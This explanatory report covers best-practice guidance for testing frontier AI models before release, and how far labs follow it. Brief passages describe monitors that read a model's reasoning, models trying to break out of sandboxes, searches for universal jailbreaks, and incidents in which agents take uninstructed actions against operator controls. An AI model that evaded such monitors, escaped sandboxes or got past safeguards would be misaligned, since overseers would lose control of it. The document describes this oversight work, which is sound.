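# Best-practice manuals for testing frontier AI models before release: what they require and whether labs follow them

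## What testing before release is and which documents guide it

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before anyone outside the company that built it can use it. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known as developers or labs, train these models. Labs test many things, including how well a model performs, but governments mostly care about tests for abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 technical report from an industry body of leading developers, lists the abilities usually tested for: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. Some labs also check whether a model can deceive people and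 undermine their control over it.

Since 2023, governments, the Forum and research groups have published guidance on how to do this testing well. Much of it is not a manual in the strict sense. Some of the documents are drafts, others are closer to lists of options, and none explains how to do the whole job.

### One model, from training to release

Labs take different paths to release. OpenAI describes its own in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dividing it into three stages. In the research stage, staff train the model and test it in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments without live internet access. They study how the model behaves and how easily a monitor reading its reasoning and actions would notice misbehaviour. They also test the sandboxes by having teams of the company's strongest models try to break out. During the second stage, internal deployment, employees use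 the model for practical work. During the third, external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move to the next stage.

Which tests are worth running depends on the stage of development. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a benchmark may reveal little about a model that has not yet had fine-tuning, the later training that adapts it to particular uses. During training, labs can track perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next fragment of a text, which takes fewer resources. If perplexity on biology papers is falling fast, the model is probably getting better at biology, which gives the lab some warning that it should prepare more intensive tests.

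Those tests tend to escalate. Suppose a lab worries that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The lab first compares the new model with an older one it judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, testing may end there. Otherwise, testers look for a specific bottleneck that would still stop an amateur. If experts believe that amateurs mostly fail at hands-on laboratory work, testers might check whether the model can get a novice through a lab protocol. If no bottleneck seems to remain, they simulate a large part of the attack, give the model to some novices and not to others, and compare how often each group succeeds. The Forum offers this order as a way to think about the problem, but labs often run the steps in parallel.

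A lab decides what to do with test results under its safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This is a published policy on which risks the lab tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The lab names in advance the capabilities it would find intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as refusal training and filters that stop a model from giving harmful help. If tests reveal one of those capabilities, the lab has to add safeguards, or reassess the risk with safeguards in place, before it goes ahead. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI says it has held back models, including GPT‑6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card,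 a report on the tests and their results.

Outsiders run some of the tests, notably two government bodies. One is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the other is CAISSI, a centre within the US standards agency NIST that was called CAISI until autumn 2026. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models. Labs often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators could see what the underlying model could do.

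AISI works in much the same way and passes its findings to the lab. It neither approves nor bans models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to compel companies to give it access to their models and relies on their goodwill. In September 2026 it did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, though it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By October it was testing other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. So the lab normally decides whether to release a model, within the limits of local law.

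### The kinds of test

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that a computer applies. The items may be multiple-choice questions, or open-ended ones that another language model marks against a rubric. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a common choice. Benchmarks are quick to run, and testers can reuse them on different models.

An agent task gives the model tools and a goal and lets it work through many steps on its own. In SWE-bench, for example, the model has to fix real problems from software projects. Testers often track the length of the tasks a model can finish. The British technology ministry (DSIT) estimated in its December 2025 *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that this length was doubling roughly every eight months for some cyber tasks.

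In expert red-teaming, specialists attack the model to find harmful things it can do or be made to do. A biologist or a hacker can follow up on a half-right answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow.

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people complete a task. Some participants attempt the task with the model and others without it, perhaps using ordinary internet search. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates. If 30% of novices completed a lab procedure with the model and 10% without it, the uplift would be 20 percentage points.

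A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get harmful help from a model despite its protections. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. DSIT reported that the time they took to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but that every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way.

These categories overlap. Red-teaming is a method that specialists can use to test either a model's raw abilities or its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing both the underlying model and the full system around it, because the two behave differently. Testers also distinguish tests of what a model can do from propensity evaluations, which test what it is likely to do.

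### The documents

Guidance on testing before release is spread across documents that different bodies wrote for different readers. Most cover one part of the work, and no single official manual covers all of it.

The earliest of the main documents is the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, days before Britain hosted an international AI safety summit. It lists nine kinds of safety practice, one of which is model evaluations and red-teaming. It describes itself as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and warns readers not to treat it as policy that anyone must enact.

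The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief gives general advice based on interviews and workshops with safety staff at its member companies. The Forum's later report on capability assessments describes methods in much more detail, but doesn't cover tests of new safeguards or the work of outside testers.

The document closest to law is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Independent experts drafted the code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. The chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

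NIST followed on 30 January 2026 with a draft, AI 800-2, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is for technical staff who test AI systems and covers automated benchmarks, from choosing an objective to reporting results. *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on it. The Network brings together testing bodies from nine countries and the EU. It completed the document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul that the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The document is for third-party evaluators, including newcomers, who will often be short of resources and who use tests that others built.

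In autumn 2026, attention moved to earlier stages of a model's life. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 12 October, warned that risks now emerge during development itself. It is perhaps more a plan for guidance than guidance itself, because AISI names the practices it thinks most urgent, offers to help develop them with industry, and says it is not seeking to mandate anything. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, reported it as technical guidance.

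Four days later NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the full definition. An agent that follows a hacker's planted instruction does not count, because someone directed it. The agencies had particularly in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, which testers often want to use. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise organisations to start or resume a test only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The guidance deals with preventing accidents during tests and has little to do with how to score the results.

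The newest document is *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801, 2026), a draft on uplift studies that NIST released for comment on 24 November.

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order defines SI as the same technologies that US law already calls AI, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains, so an "SI agent" in a NIST text is what the British and European documents call an AI agent. CAISSI got its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in the same change. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" typically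 refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December.

| Document | Issuer | Date | Written for | Testing it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging processes | UK government | October 2023 | Leading labs and readers of their policies | Evaluations and red-teaming, as one of nine practices | Published as a menu |
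| Early Best Practices (issue brief) | Frontier Model Forum | Before the 2025 report | Evaluators and the public | Safety tests in general, on models and full systems | Published as preliminary advice |
| Frontier Capability Assessments | Frontier Model Forum | 2025 | Developers | Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies for dangerous abilities | Published as a snapshot of practice |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Independent experts, for the European Commission | July 2025 | Providers of the most advanced models | Evaluations of large-scale ("systemic") risks | Final; signing is voluntary |
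| AI 800-2 | NIST | January 2026 | Technical staff who test AI systems | Automated benchmarks | Draft |
| Best Practice: Automated Evaluation | The Network | July 2026 | Third-party evaluators | Automated tests that already exist | Final |
| Towards technical best practice | AI Security Institute | October 2026 | Frontier developers | Practices and controls during development | Statement of priorities |
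| Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response | NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026 | Organisations that train or test agents | Incidents during training and testing | Final; voluntary |
| SP 2400-801 | NIST | November 2026 | People who run uplift studies | Uplift studies | Draft; comments to February 2027 |

NIST does not seem to have finished AI 800-2. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, but in July the Network still directed readers to the initial public draft. NIST has apparently kept the document's number too. The uplift draft belongs to a different series, but the September order does not require agencies to change older documents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a web page from October, still cites another document in the AI 800 series as "Draft NIST AI 800-1".

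The table lists two government documents devoted to automated benchmarks and a new draft on uplift studies, but no government manual devoted to expert red-teaming. The Network puts red-teaming, agent tasks and uplift studies outside its scope, and for the last two it refers readers to other work, including protocols from the research groups METR and RAND. Yet the Frontier Model Forum says that automated tests often give only partial insight into what a model can do, and that slower methods involving human experts produce evidence that carries over better to the real world. Public guidance is therefore most detailed for the kind of test that supports the weakest conclusions about catastrophic risk. This may simply reflect the order in which the guides are being written. The Network picked automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first, and NIST said in January that it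 expected to write guides for other kinds later.

### Conformity and influence

Readers can check whether labs do what the manuals recommend by comparing the manuals with the tests that labs run and report, mostly in their system cards. It is harder to show that a manual influenced a lab's testing, even when the tests match its recommendations, because that requires some evidence that the lab would have acted differently without the manual.

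Several of the manuals drew on the labs themselves. The British document of 2023 included processes that some labs were already using. The Forum recorded what its members' safety staff told it, and NIST based AI 800-2 partly on its work with leading American AI organisations. A lab that matches one of these manuals perfectly may therefore just be doing what it did before the manual existed, which makes it hard to tell whether the manual changed the lab's behaviour.

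## Who writes the manuals and how

Labs had more say over some manuals than others, depending partly on who wrote the first draft and partly on who could object to it before it was final.

### Four ways of writing a manual

The Frontier Model Forum used the simplest method for its issue brief, writing up what its members' safety staff told it. This gives a good picture of the current practices that members are willing to describe, but it is a poor way to find methods that no member has tried.

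NIST staff at CAISI based the draft of AI 800-2 on their own evaluations and wider research on measurement, then took comments by email for 60 days. They asked, among other things, which practices were missing and which of the listed ones were still emerging. NIST doesn't plan to publish the comments, although it warned senders that the public might be able to obtain them. Readers of the final version will be able to see what NIST changed, but often won't know who asked for the change.

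The EU's method was slower and much more public. The Commission's AI Office chose independent chairs and vice-chairs, based on their expertise and lack of financial interests, to lead four working groups. Three of the groups dealt with the most advanced models. About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the groups and related workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

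Work began in October 2024. The chairs released a first draft on 14 November (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025) and gave participants two weeks to respond. A second draft followed on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. The final text came out in July, about two months after the deadline. Participants sent 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs were clearly in a hurry, and warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they might not have got to the unchanged passages yet. Labs, which the EU calls providers, also had their own workshops with the chairs. In March 2025 the chairs said they planned more workshops for civil society groups and for companies that build on the models.

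The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its document on NIST's draft of AI 800-2, which has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's document covers the same ground as the first two parts, often referring readers to NIST for details, and mostly leaves out the third. Network members also added some material of their own, such as a British method for dividing up test items so that evaluators don't tune their prompts on the same items they use for the final score.

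The members left out whole kinds of test, such as red-teaming, and also how to interpret results. The document therefore gives evaluators a lot of help with producing a score but very little with deciding what it means. The Network doesn't explain why it left interpretation out. Perhaps ten testing bodies could agree more easily on how to run a test than on which results should worry them. But the Network says only that the text was developed from its members' work, so it is hard to know whether anyone argued for a broader one.

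### What outsiders asked NIST to change

Some commenters on AI 800-2 published their letters themselves. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers argued that benchmark evaluations focus almost exclusively on accuracy and neglect reliability. Two AI agents that each complete 70% of their tasks get the same accuracy score, even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. An operator can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but can't plan around the second agent's failures.

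The researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. They asked NIST to make reliability an objective alongside capability and to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, whereas in the draft the number of runs is mainly a setting that evaluators adjust to balance cost against uncertainty. The researchers also wanted evaluators to reword prompts, to check whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail, and to release transcripts so that others can look for harmful steps along the way.

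The case for repeated runs is a bit different for tests of dangerous abilities, because an attacker can usually try again. If a model succeeds at a harmful task on 20% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The model's unreliability therefore offers little reassurance, and a tester who ran the task only once would probably record a failure.

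It is too early to say whether NIST will accept any of this. In July, the Network took much the same approach as the draft, telling evaluators to run multiple trials but to balance the number against their budget. Its document refers readers to the Princeton group's research, but only in the list of topics it doesn't cover.

A coalition of 18 civil rights and civil society organisations made a broader complaint in the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA)'s *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), saying that the draft offers too little guidance on testing for discrimination. NFHA had tried using the draft to test whether language models steer homebuyers towards different houses because of race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure, since a well-run evaluation can miss discrimination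 if nobody decides to measure it.

The coalition wanted evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and criminal justice to check whether a model gives different answers to otherwise identical requests from people in different protected groups, and whether its outputs leave some groups worse off overall. It also asked for new benchmarks in these fields and human review, red-teaming and field testing alongside automated scores. In NFHA's own evaluation, people reading the raw data caught invented answers and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

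Some of these requests don't fit the document. NIST can't make an assessment mandatory in a voluntary guide, and a guide to benchmarks is an odd place to require monitoring after release. But the point about choosing what to measure applies just as well to tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

### One requirement through the EU drafts

The EU chairs published every draft and explained many of their changes in the second, so readers can trace a single requirement from beginning to end. Independent external testing is a good one to trace because labs and civil society groups wanted opposite things.

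The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have required companies that signed to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The chairs listed no exceptions, but they left open who would count as an appropriate tester and when outside assessment might be unnecessary or even counterproductive. The commitment went further than the AI Act, whose preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", as The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models* pointed out.

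Labs told the chairs that there weren't yet enough established outside testers, that the work could be onerous and unnecessary, and that the measure might turn into a system of pre-release approval. Other groups insisted on mandatory testing. The chairs compromised in the second draft. A lab would need outside assessors for a particular risk only if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself, or if it couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why. The chairs also made clear that labs could disagree with outsiders' recommendations.

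The third draft made external assessment the default again, except for models that could be "deemed sufficiently safe". WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, complained that companies could still avoid it by citing their internal expertise or assessments of "similarly safe" models. Euronews (2025) quoted Elias Papadopoulos of the internet lobby group DOT Europe, who regretted that third-party assessment was still mandatory when the AI Act didn't require it.

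Microsoft suggested that the EU's GPAI Code of Practice should encourage, rather than require, outside assessment before release, and only if the model posed additional risks, the lab lacked expertise and qualified assessors were available. It made this case in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which its German subsidiary sent to Germany's economics ministry on 8 April 2025, the date given in the German lobbying register (Deutscher Bundestag, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

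The chairs didn't accept this. The European Commission's final text, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to have outside evaluators test the model in addition to their own tests, and internal expertise no longer exempts them. There are two exceptions. The first covers a lab that searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but can't appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second covers a model that is at least as safe as a suitable older one. To qualify, the new model must create no materially different risk scenario and score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. A lab's most capable new model often won't qualify.

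The outsiders' role shrank, though. The second draft would have had them conduct relevant parts of the risk assessment, and the third would have had them assess risks as well as run tests. The final requirement covers only the tests. The rule is now narrower, but it is also much easier to tell whether a lab has followed it.

In the third draft, however, the chairs dropped all the performance indicators, the specific checks they had planned to attach to each measure. Examples in the second draft included whether outside assessors got access to a released model within 30 days of asking, and whether a lab let them publish their findings after a 60-day notice period. The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and told stakeholders not to expect any indicators in the final version.

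This made the code harder to check, because whether access is "adequate" is a matter of judgement, while anyone can count 30 days. On the other hand, the chairs had worried since the first draft that companies might get around badly specified indicators. For example, a lab could grant access on day 29 and still give testers too little to work with.

### The capture argument

Critics of the EU code worried that labs would end up writing their own rules. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, warned that the code, under the influence of large American technology companies, might merely legitimise existing practices. Spelled out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

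1. Labs hold most of the expertise in testing frontier models.
2. The people who write manuals need that expertise, so labs can shape the text.
3. Labs will use this influence to steer the text towards things they already do.
4. The finished manual therefore asks labs for little that is new.

Decent evidence suggests that expertise is concentrated in the labs. After finishing their work, the EU chairs said publicly that the AI Office had exceptional staff but too few of them, and that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. Microsoft argued that expert outside assessors were scarce. This can change, however. The chairs pointed out that Britain's AISI had recruited technical experts from places like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying more and hiring faster than governments usually do. Experts who come from labs may bring the labs' assumptions with them.

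Labs also shaped the EU text, at least for a while. The chairs openly linked the exemptions in the second draft to the labs' concerns. But Microsoft did not get its way on external testing, and the chairs kept harmful manipulation on the main list of risks despite its request to move it. The final text also lists qualifications such as a PhD for testing teams, which Microsoft opposed, though only as "indicative" and with work experience as an alternative. Microsoft did get a shorter document, with ten safety commitments instead of sixteen, but the chairs had been trying to streamline the code anyway. These requests come from one company's submission to a national ministry, so they don't show how much influence labs had overall.

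The Forum's issue brief largely asks for existing practice, by design, while the EU code often asks for more. The code's chairs defined "best practice" as whatever methods the providers of the most advanced models accept as the best at the time. That definition alone would let the labs set their own standard, but the chairs also defined "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, and wrote that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art.

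Step 4 also doesn't quite follow from step 3, because a requirement based on what the most careful lab does may be new to all the others.

The capture argument looks stronger when applied to what the manuals leave out. The EU code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Apart from manipulation, these are close to what labs were already testing for. Risks to fundamental rights got weaker treatment. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act were alarmed that assessing various risks to rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary" in the third draft. The final text includes privacy and non-discrimination only among the examples that labs draw on when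 looking for further risks.

Lobbying is one possible explanation. Another is that the AI Act limits "systemic risk" to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and less advanced AI systems can discriminate too.

Defenders of the labs' role can reply that guidance written without practitioners would be unusable, and the first EU draft partly supports them. The chairs asked for "appropriate" outside testers without defining the term, and participants on all sides wanted more detail, which the second draft supplied. But many practitioners work outside the labs, including the Princeton researchers and NFHA. The Princeton researchers knew from their own experiments that errors in a benchmark's answer key can make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. NFHA had learned that an evaluation can break when a company withdraws the model that grades the answers.

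Some practical knowledge has to come from labs. Microsoft objected to a measure in the third draft that would have required detailed information about a new model's risks four weeks after the lab first notified the EU about the model. Microsoft said that in most cases training wouldn't have finished by then, so the lab would be describing an unfinished model. The objection was convenient for Microsoft, but someone who had never trained a frontier model could easily have missed the problem.

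## When a recommendation becomes an obligation

Almost all of the manuals are formally voluntary, but one can become binding, for instance if a lab promises to follow it or a regulator treats it as the normal way to obey a law. How much the obligation matters depends on who can enforce it and what a lab loses by ignoring it.

### Degrees of force

| Degree of force | Example | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
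|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | NIST's draft AI 800-2 | Nobody | Perhaps some criticism |
| Public pledge | Labs' safety promises to the Biden administration | Usually nobody, unless the pledge deceived people | Reputation |
| Agreement with a government tester | CAISSI's testing agreements | The two parties, if they meant the terms to be binding | Depends on the terms |
| Signed code | The EU Code | The AI Office, by way of the AI Act | An easy way to prove compliance, and some of the regulator's trust |
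| Statute | The AI Act, California's SB 53 | A regulator or attorney general | Fines and, in the EU, possibly the right to sell the model |
| Reasonable care | A negligence lawsuit | People who suffered harm | Damages, with no fixed limit in most cases |

The order is only rough, because a broken pledge that makes the news may hurt a lab more than a broken agreement that nobody hears about.

While Joe Biden was president, the leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to develop their models safely and transparently and to share details with the centre now called CAISSI, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. A pledge like this usually gives nobody a right to sue. But US consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a lab could be in legal trouble for advertising a test it never ran. It would be much harder to pursue a lab that sincerely promised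 a test and later changed its mind.

Agreements with government testers are more specific, but outsiders often can't tell whether a lab has complied. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. They didn't provide for public transparency about the testing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, and they didn't cover every frontier lab.

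Statutes and the standard of reasonable care differ mostly in timing. A statute sets out a lab's duties in advance, and a regulator can often act before anyone gets hurt. In a negligence case, a judge or jury decides after the harm whether a sensible lab would have taken more precautions, so the lab may not learn exactly what reasonable care required until it loses the case.

### How the EU code gets its force

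The AI Act binds a lab whether or not it has signed the code. The code's Safety and Security chapter sets out how labs can meet four duties in Article 55 of the Act. According to a summary by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them for systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. For now, the EU counts a model among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, do the same for Article 53, which covers a much wider group of models.

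The Act is vague about how to carry out these duties, and the code supplies the detail. Under the legal text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a lab may rely on the code to "demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard (a formal European standard) exists. Only a harmonised standard gives a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a lab that follows it is obeying the Act. CSET is therefore not quite right to say that the code's signatories get this presumption. The difference may be small in practice, because the Commission and the AI Board have both confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance, but a signatory still has to show that it did what the code requires.

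Signing has other benefits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, and it expects to trust them more because they are open about their methods. The AI Office also promised that for the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

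A lab that doesn't sign the code has to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code. So even a lab that rejects the code may have to compare itself against it. The Commission says non-signatories may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about how they are complying.

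By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove in another way that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. Meta, which said in 2025 that it wouldn't sign, isn't on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The total is a poor guide to how many frontier labs the safety chapter covers, because companies with no model in the most advanced class can sign the code too.

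The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the office can request information, request access to a model to test it, require a lab to reduce risks, issue fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission says its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with labs, and that it may use these powers if the talks aren't enough. Labs have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

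The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a lab for infringing the Act, withholding information or giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model, or failing to take a measure the Commission has requested. Breaking the code is not on the list. The Commission must take a lab's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, but the text doesn't specify whether a broken commitment should increase the fine.

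Suppose a signatory releases its most capable model yet without appointing outside testers, although qualified ones were available. It has clearly broken the code. The AI Office would probably raise this in a compliance dialogue, and could then demand documents or test the model itself. But the Commission could fine the lab for skipping outside tests only if it found that the lab had infringed the Act, whose preamble also accepts internal testing. The lab could argue that its own tests were good enough. A lab that had never signed could make the same argument without having to explain a broken commitment.

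The code's requirement for outside testing is therefore a strong default, not a legal rule, and a lab has to justify departing from it. A signatory that finds the requirement too burdensome can also withdraw from the code at any time, but the Act's duties would still apply.

Enforcement depends heavily on the AI Office, because journalists, rivals and other outsiders see little of the evidence and often couldn't check a suspected breach. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must give the office their full, unredacted safety frameworks within five business days of confirming them, and a report on each model before release. CSET points out that signatories only have to publish summaries, and only under limited conditions.

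The office may not have enough people for this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts could help. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an EU regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out how the Commission selects independent experts to evaluate models and what technical access labs must give.

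### The American framework

As written, US federal policy looks much less binding. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

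The order sets no penalty for a lab that declines to take part, and it states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers stayed out, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

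Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says the unpublished letter required export licences before the company could make its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, available to any foreign person anywhere. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the requirement covered foreign staff at American companies. Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone, including Americans.

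On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the directive. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions later that month. The department never published anything about the episode in the Federal Register, where US agencies normally announce their rules.

Lawfare described this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The legal basis was doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review called the export regulations a strained fit, partly because the department's export office had said that potential access to something that doesn't exist yet, such as an answer a model hasn't written, does not count as a release. A Biden-era rule would have added model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to the control list, but the Trump administration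 rescinded it in May 2025. These legal problems didn't help Anthropic much in June, when its best models were offline within about a day.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said that the government had asked it to. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

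The administration completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It consists of cybersecurity assessments meant to measure how well a model can attack computer systems before it is released. The text is still secret. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the White House still declined to produce key documents in the autumn, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

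In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. He had already argued this at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group very critical of the president. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do, because every lab now knows what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation had reached a similar view by the end of June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

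The word fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic needed licences, though only for foreign users, while OpenAI agreed to a request. Conner infers that OpenAI agreed because of the implicit threat. That is plausible given the timing, but OpenAI mentions only the request in its statement. It is hard to say how far this applies to other labs, since nobody outside the process can read the rules.

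Ordinary licensing would in some ways be easier for labs, because applicants can usually look up the criteria and can often appeal a refusal. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wrote that the review process had run without published criteria or defined timelines. She accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable in principle, and that some methods have to stay secret. But for decades, US export rules have included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. It could do something similar for AI.

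The published manuals play little part in this system. The order tells other agencies to consult NIST's director, among other officials, but the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this dual role. A lab could follow AI 800-2 fully and still not know whether the government would delay its next release.

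### Promises that state laws can enforce

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It lets labs design their own safety practices but requires them to publish and follow those practices. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state trusts the companies to manage the risks because they have much of the technical expertise, but gives public bodies ways to check their claims.

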